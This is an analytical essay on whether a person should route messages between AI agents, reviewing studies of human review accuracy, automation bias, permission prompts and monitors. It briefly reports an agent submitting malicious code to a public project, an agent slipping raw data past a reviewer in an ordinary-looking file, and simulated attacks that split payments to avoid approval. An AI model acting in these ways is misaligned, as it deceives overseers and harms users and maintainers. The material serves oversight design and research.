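The audit weakens the argument that routing is necessary because agents can't correct each other. Over the three experiments, agents caught 208 errors that someone else had made, and the scientist caught 55. The X-ray team's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than most of those in the runs Huang and colleagues studied, which may partly explain why the results differ. But the two studies count different things, and 55 errors is still a substantial contribution from one of six participants.

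### What the scientist noticed

The scientist often caught errors by looking at plots. In the third experiment, the team had set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist saw from a plot that the measured positions still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the positions then found the fault in its program and corrected it.

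A person routing the messages who read nothing else would have seen a correct statement that the setting was 0.01 mm. The setting had no effect, but that was visible only in the results.

The scientist also noticed that the measurements had shifted towards the wrong kind of particle packing, and that the analysis had reported orientations where the data had no valid peaks. Agents were more likely to find problems by reading code and logs. The scientist made only one reported fix in all three experiments, and mainly helped by noticing when a result made no physical sense and telling the agents.

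Messages carried many errors that a reader might have caught. Between 32 and 41% of corrections fixed only a mistaken belief, such as a misread result or a wrong diagnosis, and required no change to code or settings. But an organisation that wants what this scientist provided should make sure someone sees the plots, test results and files, which a rule about messages doesn't guarantee. The study followed only one scientist on one instrument, so other people might do much better or worse.

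### Errors the person adds

The same scientist introduced 21 errors: five in the first experiment, nine in the second and seven in the third. Most were slips, misread information or poor estimates. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, supplied a value off by a factor of ten, and said the team hadn't collected any data when the files were already on disk.

Agents caught 19 of the 21 errors, and the scientist caught the other two. The agents could catch them because they had the files and the calibration data. With a strict human router, a receiving agent may have no independent source to check against.

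A simple calculation gives the number of mistakes a router can afford. Suppose a share *p* of messages contains an error, the router catches a share *h* of those, and the router introduces an error into a share *e* of the correct ones. After routing, the share of messages with an error is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. This is lower than *p* only if

*e* < *ph* / (1 − *p*).

If one message in 200 is wrong and the router catches 40% of the errors, the router breaks even by introducing errors into about one correct message in 500. If one message in 20 is wrong, the break-even rate is about one in 50. The router therefore has to be more careful when the agents are more accurate. This assumes that the router's errors do as much harm as the agents' errors, but they may do more because the agents' messages all pass through the router.

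Copying by hand probably wouldn't meet the stricter limit for long, since fujibee occasionally made pasting mistakes that way. Software that forwards the original text at the press of a button would prevent most of these mistakes, but it can't stop a router from changing a correct figure to a wrong one.

A router can also do harm without adding anything false. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with human participation, includes an audit of 13 tasks that succeeded under one form of participation and failed under another. A model classified the cause of failure as input that came too early in seven cases, redundant or distracting input in six, and misleading input in none. Adding advice to messages that were already good enough may therefore be a mistake.

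### People checking a single agent

Experiments on people who check one agent are less like routing than the X-ray audit is. But in these experiments, unlike in the audit, the researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can count the errors that people miss.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants had the agent run three tasks at once: adding a pizza to a shopping cart, listing the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

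Ten of the 12 completed aquarium answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. A router who relies on an agent's account of its actions could easily make the same mistake.

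The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Written summary with links to screenshots | 52% |
| List of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This complicates the design of handoffs, because messages that set out what the sender did and why are the most useful to the next agent but may also reassure a human reader who hasn't checked any of the steps.

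In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Participants took 230 seconds on average to correctly reject a wrong answer, compared with 271 seconds using the ordinary log. But their overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement.

That small gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The published averages imply that they spotted 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary log and the same number with the new display. They were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log.

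A better display might therefore help a router work faster without catching more errors. More errors might even get through if the router's confidence leads other people to check less.

### Plenty of checking, but of the wrong things

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that laziness is mostly not to blame for misses like these. They had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

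They fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

The researchers traced how far the checking got in each of the 71 cases.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
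| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two further defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows. People nearly always checked something, but often they only reran the supplied example or told the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. To catch the defect without reading the code, the participant had to think of testing a refund.

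A router faces the same difficulty with less to work with, since a message often can't be run. If the router makes a generic check, such as asking the research agent "are you sure?" about the request limit, the agent may repeat the figure. The router would probably expose the error with a specific check, such as asking for the line in the documentation that gives the limit.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents didn't help. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so an organisation can't apply the 39% figure to its own messages.

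Feedback may help too. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how they had done, and the share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the rise, but telling routers which errors they missed would take little effort.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is worrying for a router who sees mostly correct messages.

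### Finding an error and fixing it

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing a person who edits the messages between agents. They built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a user rewind a run, change a message and let the agents continue from there. They tried it on two questions that a team of five agents had failed to answer. One was how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year.

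Six people first looked for the errors. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about ten reading before they changed anything. They found that the orchestrator hadn't told the web-browsing agent to sort the table of statistics, that the browsing agent had misread the table, and that the team of agents tended to fall back on a famous player instead of the right one.

The researchers gave eight other people a list of these errors and 30 minutes to steer the team to the correct answer, and only two succeeded.

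These eight people knew that the run had failed and what had gone wrong, and they could rewind it repeatedly. A person routing messages on a live job has none of these advantages. However, the agents were much weaker than today's, and newer agents might respond better to a corrected message.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when agents detected errors themselves. In 29 of the 95 failed runs, an agent or an automatic check flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. Blocking a wrong message without correcting its sender would also leave the false belief in place.

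### Knowing enough to judge

A person who routes messages for a mixed team has to judge several kinds of work. In a small preliminary test for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors. The researchers asked them to identify any problems, without hinting that the errors were deliberate.

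All three readers noticed an ethical problem with the design, which involved surveillance of users. Only the programmer spotted a security flaw that could let an attacker interfere with the database. The third error was a contradiction about whether the system processed data immediately or in batches. The programmer raised a related concern but didn't identify the contradiction, and the psychologists missed it.

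Three readers are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result is consistent with the difference between beginners and advanced programmers in the coding experiment. A firm could send security messages to one person and legal messages to another, but then no one would see all the messages.

Someone outside the process can also have the right knowledge. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes a student who recognised malicious code that an agent being tested at the UK AI Security Institute had submitted to a public software project. The student warned the maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

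### What air traffic control adds

Aviation has relied for decades on people checking spoken messages. A controller tells a pilot to descend to a particular altitude, the pilot reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Controllers sometimes miss a wrong read-back, which is called a hearback error.

Even so, the controller has an easier job than a human router, because the controller gave the instruction and knows what the pilot should repeat. A router who receives a figure from the research agent usually doesn't know the right answer in advance. A high catch rate for read-backs would therefore be weak evidence that routers can catch false statements. It would be better evidence that people can catch errors when an agent repeats their own instructions back to them.

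A different problem arises when a person's instruction conflicts with one that machines have coordinated directly. This happened before a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. A Bashkirian Airlines passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on crossing paths at the same altitude. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

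The controller, in Zurich, was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and he noticed the danger late. He told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the jet's crew to climb and the cargo plane's crew to descend. The jet's crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided. All 71 people on the two planes died.

The controller repeated his order to descend after TCAS had told the jet's crew to climb. He didn't know that his order contradicted TCAS, because the system didn't send its instructions to the ground. German accident investigators later concluded that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller's, unless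 doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

Designers of agent teams should decide in advance whose instruction takes priority. This matters most in mixed designs, where agents message each other directly and a person can also step in. Suppose two coding agents agree that one of them will change a shared file, and a supervisor who hasn't seen the agreement tells the other to do it. Both may then edit the file, even though the instruction was reasonable given what the supervisor knew.

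The accident is a weak argument for letting agents overrule people in general. TCAS does one narrow job using measurements of aircraft positions, and aviation authorities test and approve it for that job. Two language models that agree on a request limit may share the same mistake. The controller at Überlingen also wasn't a human router, because the TCAS signals never passed through him. A strict router would at least have known what the two systems were proposing.

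The greatest difference is the time available. A coding agent that is unsure about a request limit can usually stop and wait for a decision, but the aircraft couldn't, and a person couldn't have relayed the TCAS signals in the seconds before the collision.

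## What volume does to attention

Most of the people in those studies checked a few items and knew that checking was their task. A human router may have to read hundreds of messages a day, nearly all of them correct, for months. The router may tire, come to trust the agents too readily, stop expecting errors because they are rare, or lose the skill to recognise them. Researchers have measured each of these effects, but rarely in people who read messages between agents.

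### Anthropic's experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic released what seems to be the largest published test of people approving what agents propose. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Each worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

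The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so a tester placed behind it would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

Testers did worse as sessions got longer. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

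### What a 97% approval rate means

People approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of requests, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. IMDA treats a very low rejection rate as a warning sign, but that sign needs support from other evidence, such as whether reviewers catch planted errors.

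People may also approve quickly on purpose. In interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked less when the stakes were low or time was short, and some described this as a deliberate choice. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been supervising differently rather than less. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns vendors not to read repeated approval as growing trust, because it can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

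According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. People who route messages between agents would have the same reason to want to let them through unreviewed, though an organisation can forbid it.

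### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment a week before it began making auto mode the default, and the low figure for humans was a main argument for the change. The announcement gives the counts but doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how easy they were to recognise.

The artificial setting probably lowered the human figure too. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a mistake had no consequences for them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker where experts did a task from their own job. An engineer guarding a live database would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic concedes in its earlier account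 of building auto mode that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

Among real user sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the kind of work they did.

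The fall from 17% to 5% also needs careful interpretation, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

Dangerous commands can also be easier to spot than errors in messages. Anyone who can read a command that deletes a database can see that it's dangerous, but a message with the wrong request limit looks normal. A router who has followed the whole job may still notice a contradiction. The 13.6% figure shows how bad habitual approval can get, but it's a poor forecast for any particular router.

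### Four hundred messages a day

Suppose a router handles 400 messages a day and one in 200 contains a serious error. The router then receives two such messages a day, or 40 in a month of 20 working days.

| Catch rate | Errors stopped per day | Errors that get through per month | Messages read for each error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.27 | about 35 | about 1,470 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 20 | 400 |
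| 90% | 1.8 | 4 | about 220 |

A router who catches 13.6% of errors stops one roughly every four working days. If the router's catch rate also fell as the testers' did, from 17% for the first 50 messages to 5% for the other 350, it would average 6.5%, and the router would stop fewer than three of the month's 40 errors. A router who caught 90% would be well worth having, but no published study of people checking agents' work seems to have found a rate that high.

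### Accepting what the machine proposes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes automation bias produces into errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system didn't flag. A router makes the first kind of error by forwarding the wrong request limit because the research agent sounded sure, and the second by assuming the code is fine because the reviewing agent raised no objection.

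The experiment closest to a router's work is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted errors. They caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions. The physicians were experts in the subject, which a router for a mixed team of agents often won't be. The catch rate alone doesn't show how far misplaced trust explains the missed errors.

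Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The effect isn't always so large. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. People can also reject correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of members of the public and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy followed incorrect advice, but both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

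Volume makes automation bias worse because checking takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot to think about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. Software that lets a router forward a message with one click but requires a written paragraph to send it back therefore encourages forwarding.

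### Tiring over a session

Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long, monotonous task the vigilance decrement. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) defines it by the probability of a critical error, which rises the longer a person works.

The fall from 17% to 5% that Anthropic reported is the most relevant measurement for work with agents, but tiredness, expectation or both could have caused it. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has been working for longer and has also learned to expect harmless prompts. A break would help with the tiredness but might not change the expectation.

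### When errors are rare

Expectation has a large effect of its own. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment to examine this effect in visual search, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They distinguished sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person needs before reporting one). When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence, but their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat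 smaller than the average.

The standard formulas show what this means for a router. If *H* is the share of bad messages that the router holds back and *F* is the share of good messages held back by mistake, then

sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A router who holds back 80% of bad messages and 20% of good ones has a *d*′ of 1.68 and a *c* of zero. With 400 messages a day, this router stops 1.6 of the two errors but also holds up about 80 good messages. People will complain, and the router will become more reluctant to hold anything back. If *c* rises to 0.84 and *d*′ stays the same, the router holds back only about 18 good messages a day but catches just half of the errors.

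This is a sensible response to rare errors if all wrong decisions are equally harmful, because it cuts their number from about 80 a day to 19. But the router misses 0.6 more errors for every 61 needless holds it avoids, so the response is a bad one if a missed error does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless hold.

Adding more reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of those images on average, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each reviewer independently catches a share *p* of errors, a majority of three catches *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is less than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. If each reviewer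 caught 13.6% of errors, a majority of three would catch only 5%.

Letting any one of the three reviewers stop a message would raise the figure to about 35%, but only if they missed different errors. Reviewers who all expect messages to be fine will tend to miss the same errors. This rule would also hold back more good messages.

All of these studies used images, and in most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, 2 to 5% of searches contained a target. An error in one message out of 200 would be a rate of 0.5%, which is below that range.

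### Skills that go unused

A router who spends months forwarding messages about code may stop writing code. The evidence that this damages their judgement is more mixed than the evidence on rare errors.

*Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a trial that Anthropic ran in January 2026 with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who did exercises with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension quiz immediately afterwards. The quiz measured how well people learned something new, so it doesn't show that they lost skills they already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a contrary result from an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those given access to an assistant scored higher when later tested without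 it. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection.

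Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They found no loss of skill. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, not a significant difference. But these doctors did the procedure themselves throughout, and a full-time router might get no such practice.

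### Design that wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarize these effects in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They blame much of this on design. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe. The agents produce material faster than anyone can review it, and developers mostly measure success by speed, accuracy and volume of work.

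They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a confidently worded summary without checking it, and the developer counts the approval as a success. Training then favours summaries that are easy to approve, which makes the next reviewer less careful. In a routed team, this could happen if a developer trained agents on which messages the router let through.

Mitchell and colleagues think better design can slow or prevent the decline. They want developers to add friction at important points, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. They want employers to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI, and to make sure the person who approves work doesn't benefit from approving it. Most developers who relay messages for their own projects would not meet that last condition.

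One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but their slogan goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's experiment supports a decline within a session, but the colonoscopy studies leave it unclear whether there is lasting harm.

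Some evidence supports the claim that design matters. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) cites a study by Sankaranarayanan in which people with unrestricted AI built software as productively as people whose AI use was scaffolded, meaning structured to support their own work. When both groups later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the scaffolded group.

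### Fewer and larger decisions

Sending the router only the messages most likely to contain errors leaves more time for each and makes errors less rare among them. Suppose software selects 20 of the 400 messages and these include 80% of the serious errors. The 20 messages then contain 1.6 serious errors on average, a rate of 8% instead of 0.5%. Research on rare targets suggests that the router's catch rate should rise.

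No one seems to have tested this directly with agents. The gap between the rejection rates for commands and plans fits the idea, but commands and plans differ in too many ways for the gap to prove it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates reviewers who become more likely to approve with each prompt. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. The simulated attacks also succeeded when an agent split a payment into small pieces and no rule limited the total, because nobody received an approval request.

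Grouping messages by decision is a promising approach. A router who sees on one screen everything the agents have said about the request limit is more likely to notice that two figures conflict. However, the agents would have to wait until the group was complete.

### Planted errors

Airports in many countries test their baggage screeners by projecting false images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A screener who detects one learns immediately that it was a test, and the results show who needs more training. An organisation could test its routers in the same way with false messages, provided its software withdrew any they missed before an agent received them.

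Planted targets can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters. In one experiment, adding planted targets with feedback raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students searched for two different letters, and planting only one of them did not make students better at finding the other. Planting messages with wrong units might therefore help a router notice wrong units but not a missing reason.

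In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers into the work of 290 people on a medical-labelling platform. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of these images showed one than when a fifth did, but they also raised more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planted cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan.

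Caruso and colleagues found that people missed rare targets more often in experiments that gave feedback after every search, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Feedback on planted errors has the opposite effect, because it makes errors seem more common. A router should therefore get immediate feedback on planted errors, but should not be told each time an ordinary message was fine.

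Becker and colleagues' first experiment used one planted trial for every five real ones. At that ratio, the router with 400 messages would have to read another 80. Measuring the router's catch rate takes far fewer planted messages. Five planted errors a day would give 100 results in a month, enough to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such tests but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results for other purposes.

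### Rotation

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of what rotating reviewers could achieve. If eight people each read 50 of the day's 400 messages and caught 17% of the errors, they'd stop about seven of the month's 40 errors. One person whose catch rate fell to 5% after the first 50 messages would stop fewer than three. Rotation would more than double the number stopped, but even fresh reviewers would miss most errors.

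But none of the eight would see the whole exchange. Short breaks avoid that problem, but the agents would have to wait. Errors would be just as rare with either measure.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Giving the reviewer something to check against has the best support. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those drafts, and a reviewer can compare a draft with what the speaker said.

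Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with agents in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The agent has copied the raw invoices into the file, but a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

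In one study, 80 volunteers, divided into four groups, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. A separate monitor recorded what the agent had done, so the evidence didn't depend on the agent's own account.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
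| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from providing the evidence. Organising it seemed to help further, but the groups were too small to rule out no added benefit. With each of the fuller displays, reviewers let through 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. The study also didn't compare the monitor's record with an agent's own account, so it supports giving reviewers evidence more directly than it supports making that evidence independent of the agent.

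Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. If a router behaved the same way with 400 messages and two errors a day, they would stop about 1.5 of the errors using the best display, but would also hold up around 56 good messages. Reading all 400 messages would take about three hours and forty minutes. In practice, the router would probably start holding back fewer messages and missing more errors.

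Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions itself, without a person. One agent then carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs containing an attack, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. They suggest that people are most useful where the monitor reports that it lacks the evidence to decide. A message system could likewise deliver a request limit that matches the provider's documentation and send the router only the figures it can't confirm.

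## What the delay costs

A message that takes 30 seconds to read may spend an hour in the queue, and the agent that needs it may have nothing else to do while it waits. How much this matters depends on how busy the reviewer is, how often the agents write to each other, and how much harm a mistake in an unread message would do.

### How long a message waits

Suppose messages reach the person at random at an average rate of *a* an hour, and the person can clear *m* an hour, one at a time in order of arrival. If reading times also vary at random, the mean time from a message's arrival to its release is

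1/(*m* − *a*) hours.

The table shows the result for a person who can clear 60 messages an hour.

| Messages arriving per hour | Share of time the person is busy | Mean time through the router |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 42 | 70% | 3.3 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |

The wait grows so fast because the person can't use idle time to read messages that haven't arrived yet. If no message arrives for five minutes and then five arrive together, four of them have to wait. A person with little spare time takes a long while to clear each cluster. If messages arrive as fast as the person can read them, or faster, the backlog keeps growing.

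With two rounds of revision, the exchange-rate job needs seven messages. If each takes ten minutes to pass through the human router, routing adds 70 minutes to a job on which the agents' own work might take 15 minutes.

The formula also holds only if someone is always available to route messages. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon that produced two accepted improvements to the code. If a team of agents did similar work at night with a human routing their messages, a message sent at 6 p.m. would wait until someone came in the next morning.

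A second reader taking messages from the same queue would cut the ten-minute average delay to about 75 seconds, but neither reader would see the whole exchange. The router can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers with the best evidence took twice as long per request as those who saw only a short description. A manager who judges a router by queue length therefore rewards quick approvals.

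### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and on interaction effort, which is roughly how long the person needs to get it going again:

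fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

If an agent works for nine minutes between messages and each message takes a minute of the person's time, the fan-out is ten.

At that size, the person would have no idle time even if messages arrived at regular intervals. In practice, messages bunch up and some agents sit idle while they wait. The next table applies the queue model to agents that stop working while they wait, again with an average of nine minutes of work and one minute of reading.

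| Agents in the team | Agents working at any moment | Mean time through the router |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 9.0 | 11 minutes |

Doubling the team from ten to twenty agents adds only one and a half working agents, because most of the extra agents are waiting. The queue doesn't grow forever here, since a waiting agent sends no new messages.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

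fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones, and researchers measured how long the drones waited for their operator. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36 to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

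The longest waits occurred when operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed help. These averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. A person routing messages from an inbox can see what is waiting, so they should have this problem less. It is more serious for someone supervising agents that mostly run by themselves, as in the designs that call in a person only at chosen points.

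Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, a router who can clear 60 messages an hour should receive no more than 42.

Even the corrected formulas may be optimistic. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a user study in which the two most common models both overestimated how many robots a person could handle. It attributes the error to the gap between how long a robot can work alone and how long the person thinks it can. A person who misjudges this time may check on an agent too early, which wastes attention, or too late, which leaves the agent idle.

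Requiring a person to route every message makes much of an agent's independence useless. If an agent can work for 11 hours without help and a person then spends half an hour reviewing the result, the fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can handle, is 23. If the same agent has to message another agent every five minutes, and the person takes a minute to route each message, the fan-out falls to six.

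Telling agents to send fewer messages helps only if the messages don't get proportionally longer. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that works alone for a long time but needs its instructions in formal logic. Writing them could take so long that the person gains nothing.

### A ceiling on the whole team

Computer scientists use a simple rule, Amdahl's law, for work that is only partly shareable. If a share *s* of a job has to pass through one person and *n* agents divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

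1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

When *s* is a tenth, ten agents make the job 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the person's tenth still takes as long as before.

The same limit applies when the agents get faster. A job might take 90 minutes of the agents' work and ten minutes of the router's. If new models work ten times as fast, the job takes 19 minutes, and the router's share of the total time rises from a tenth to more than half.

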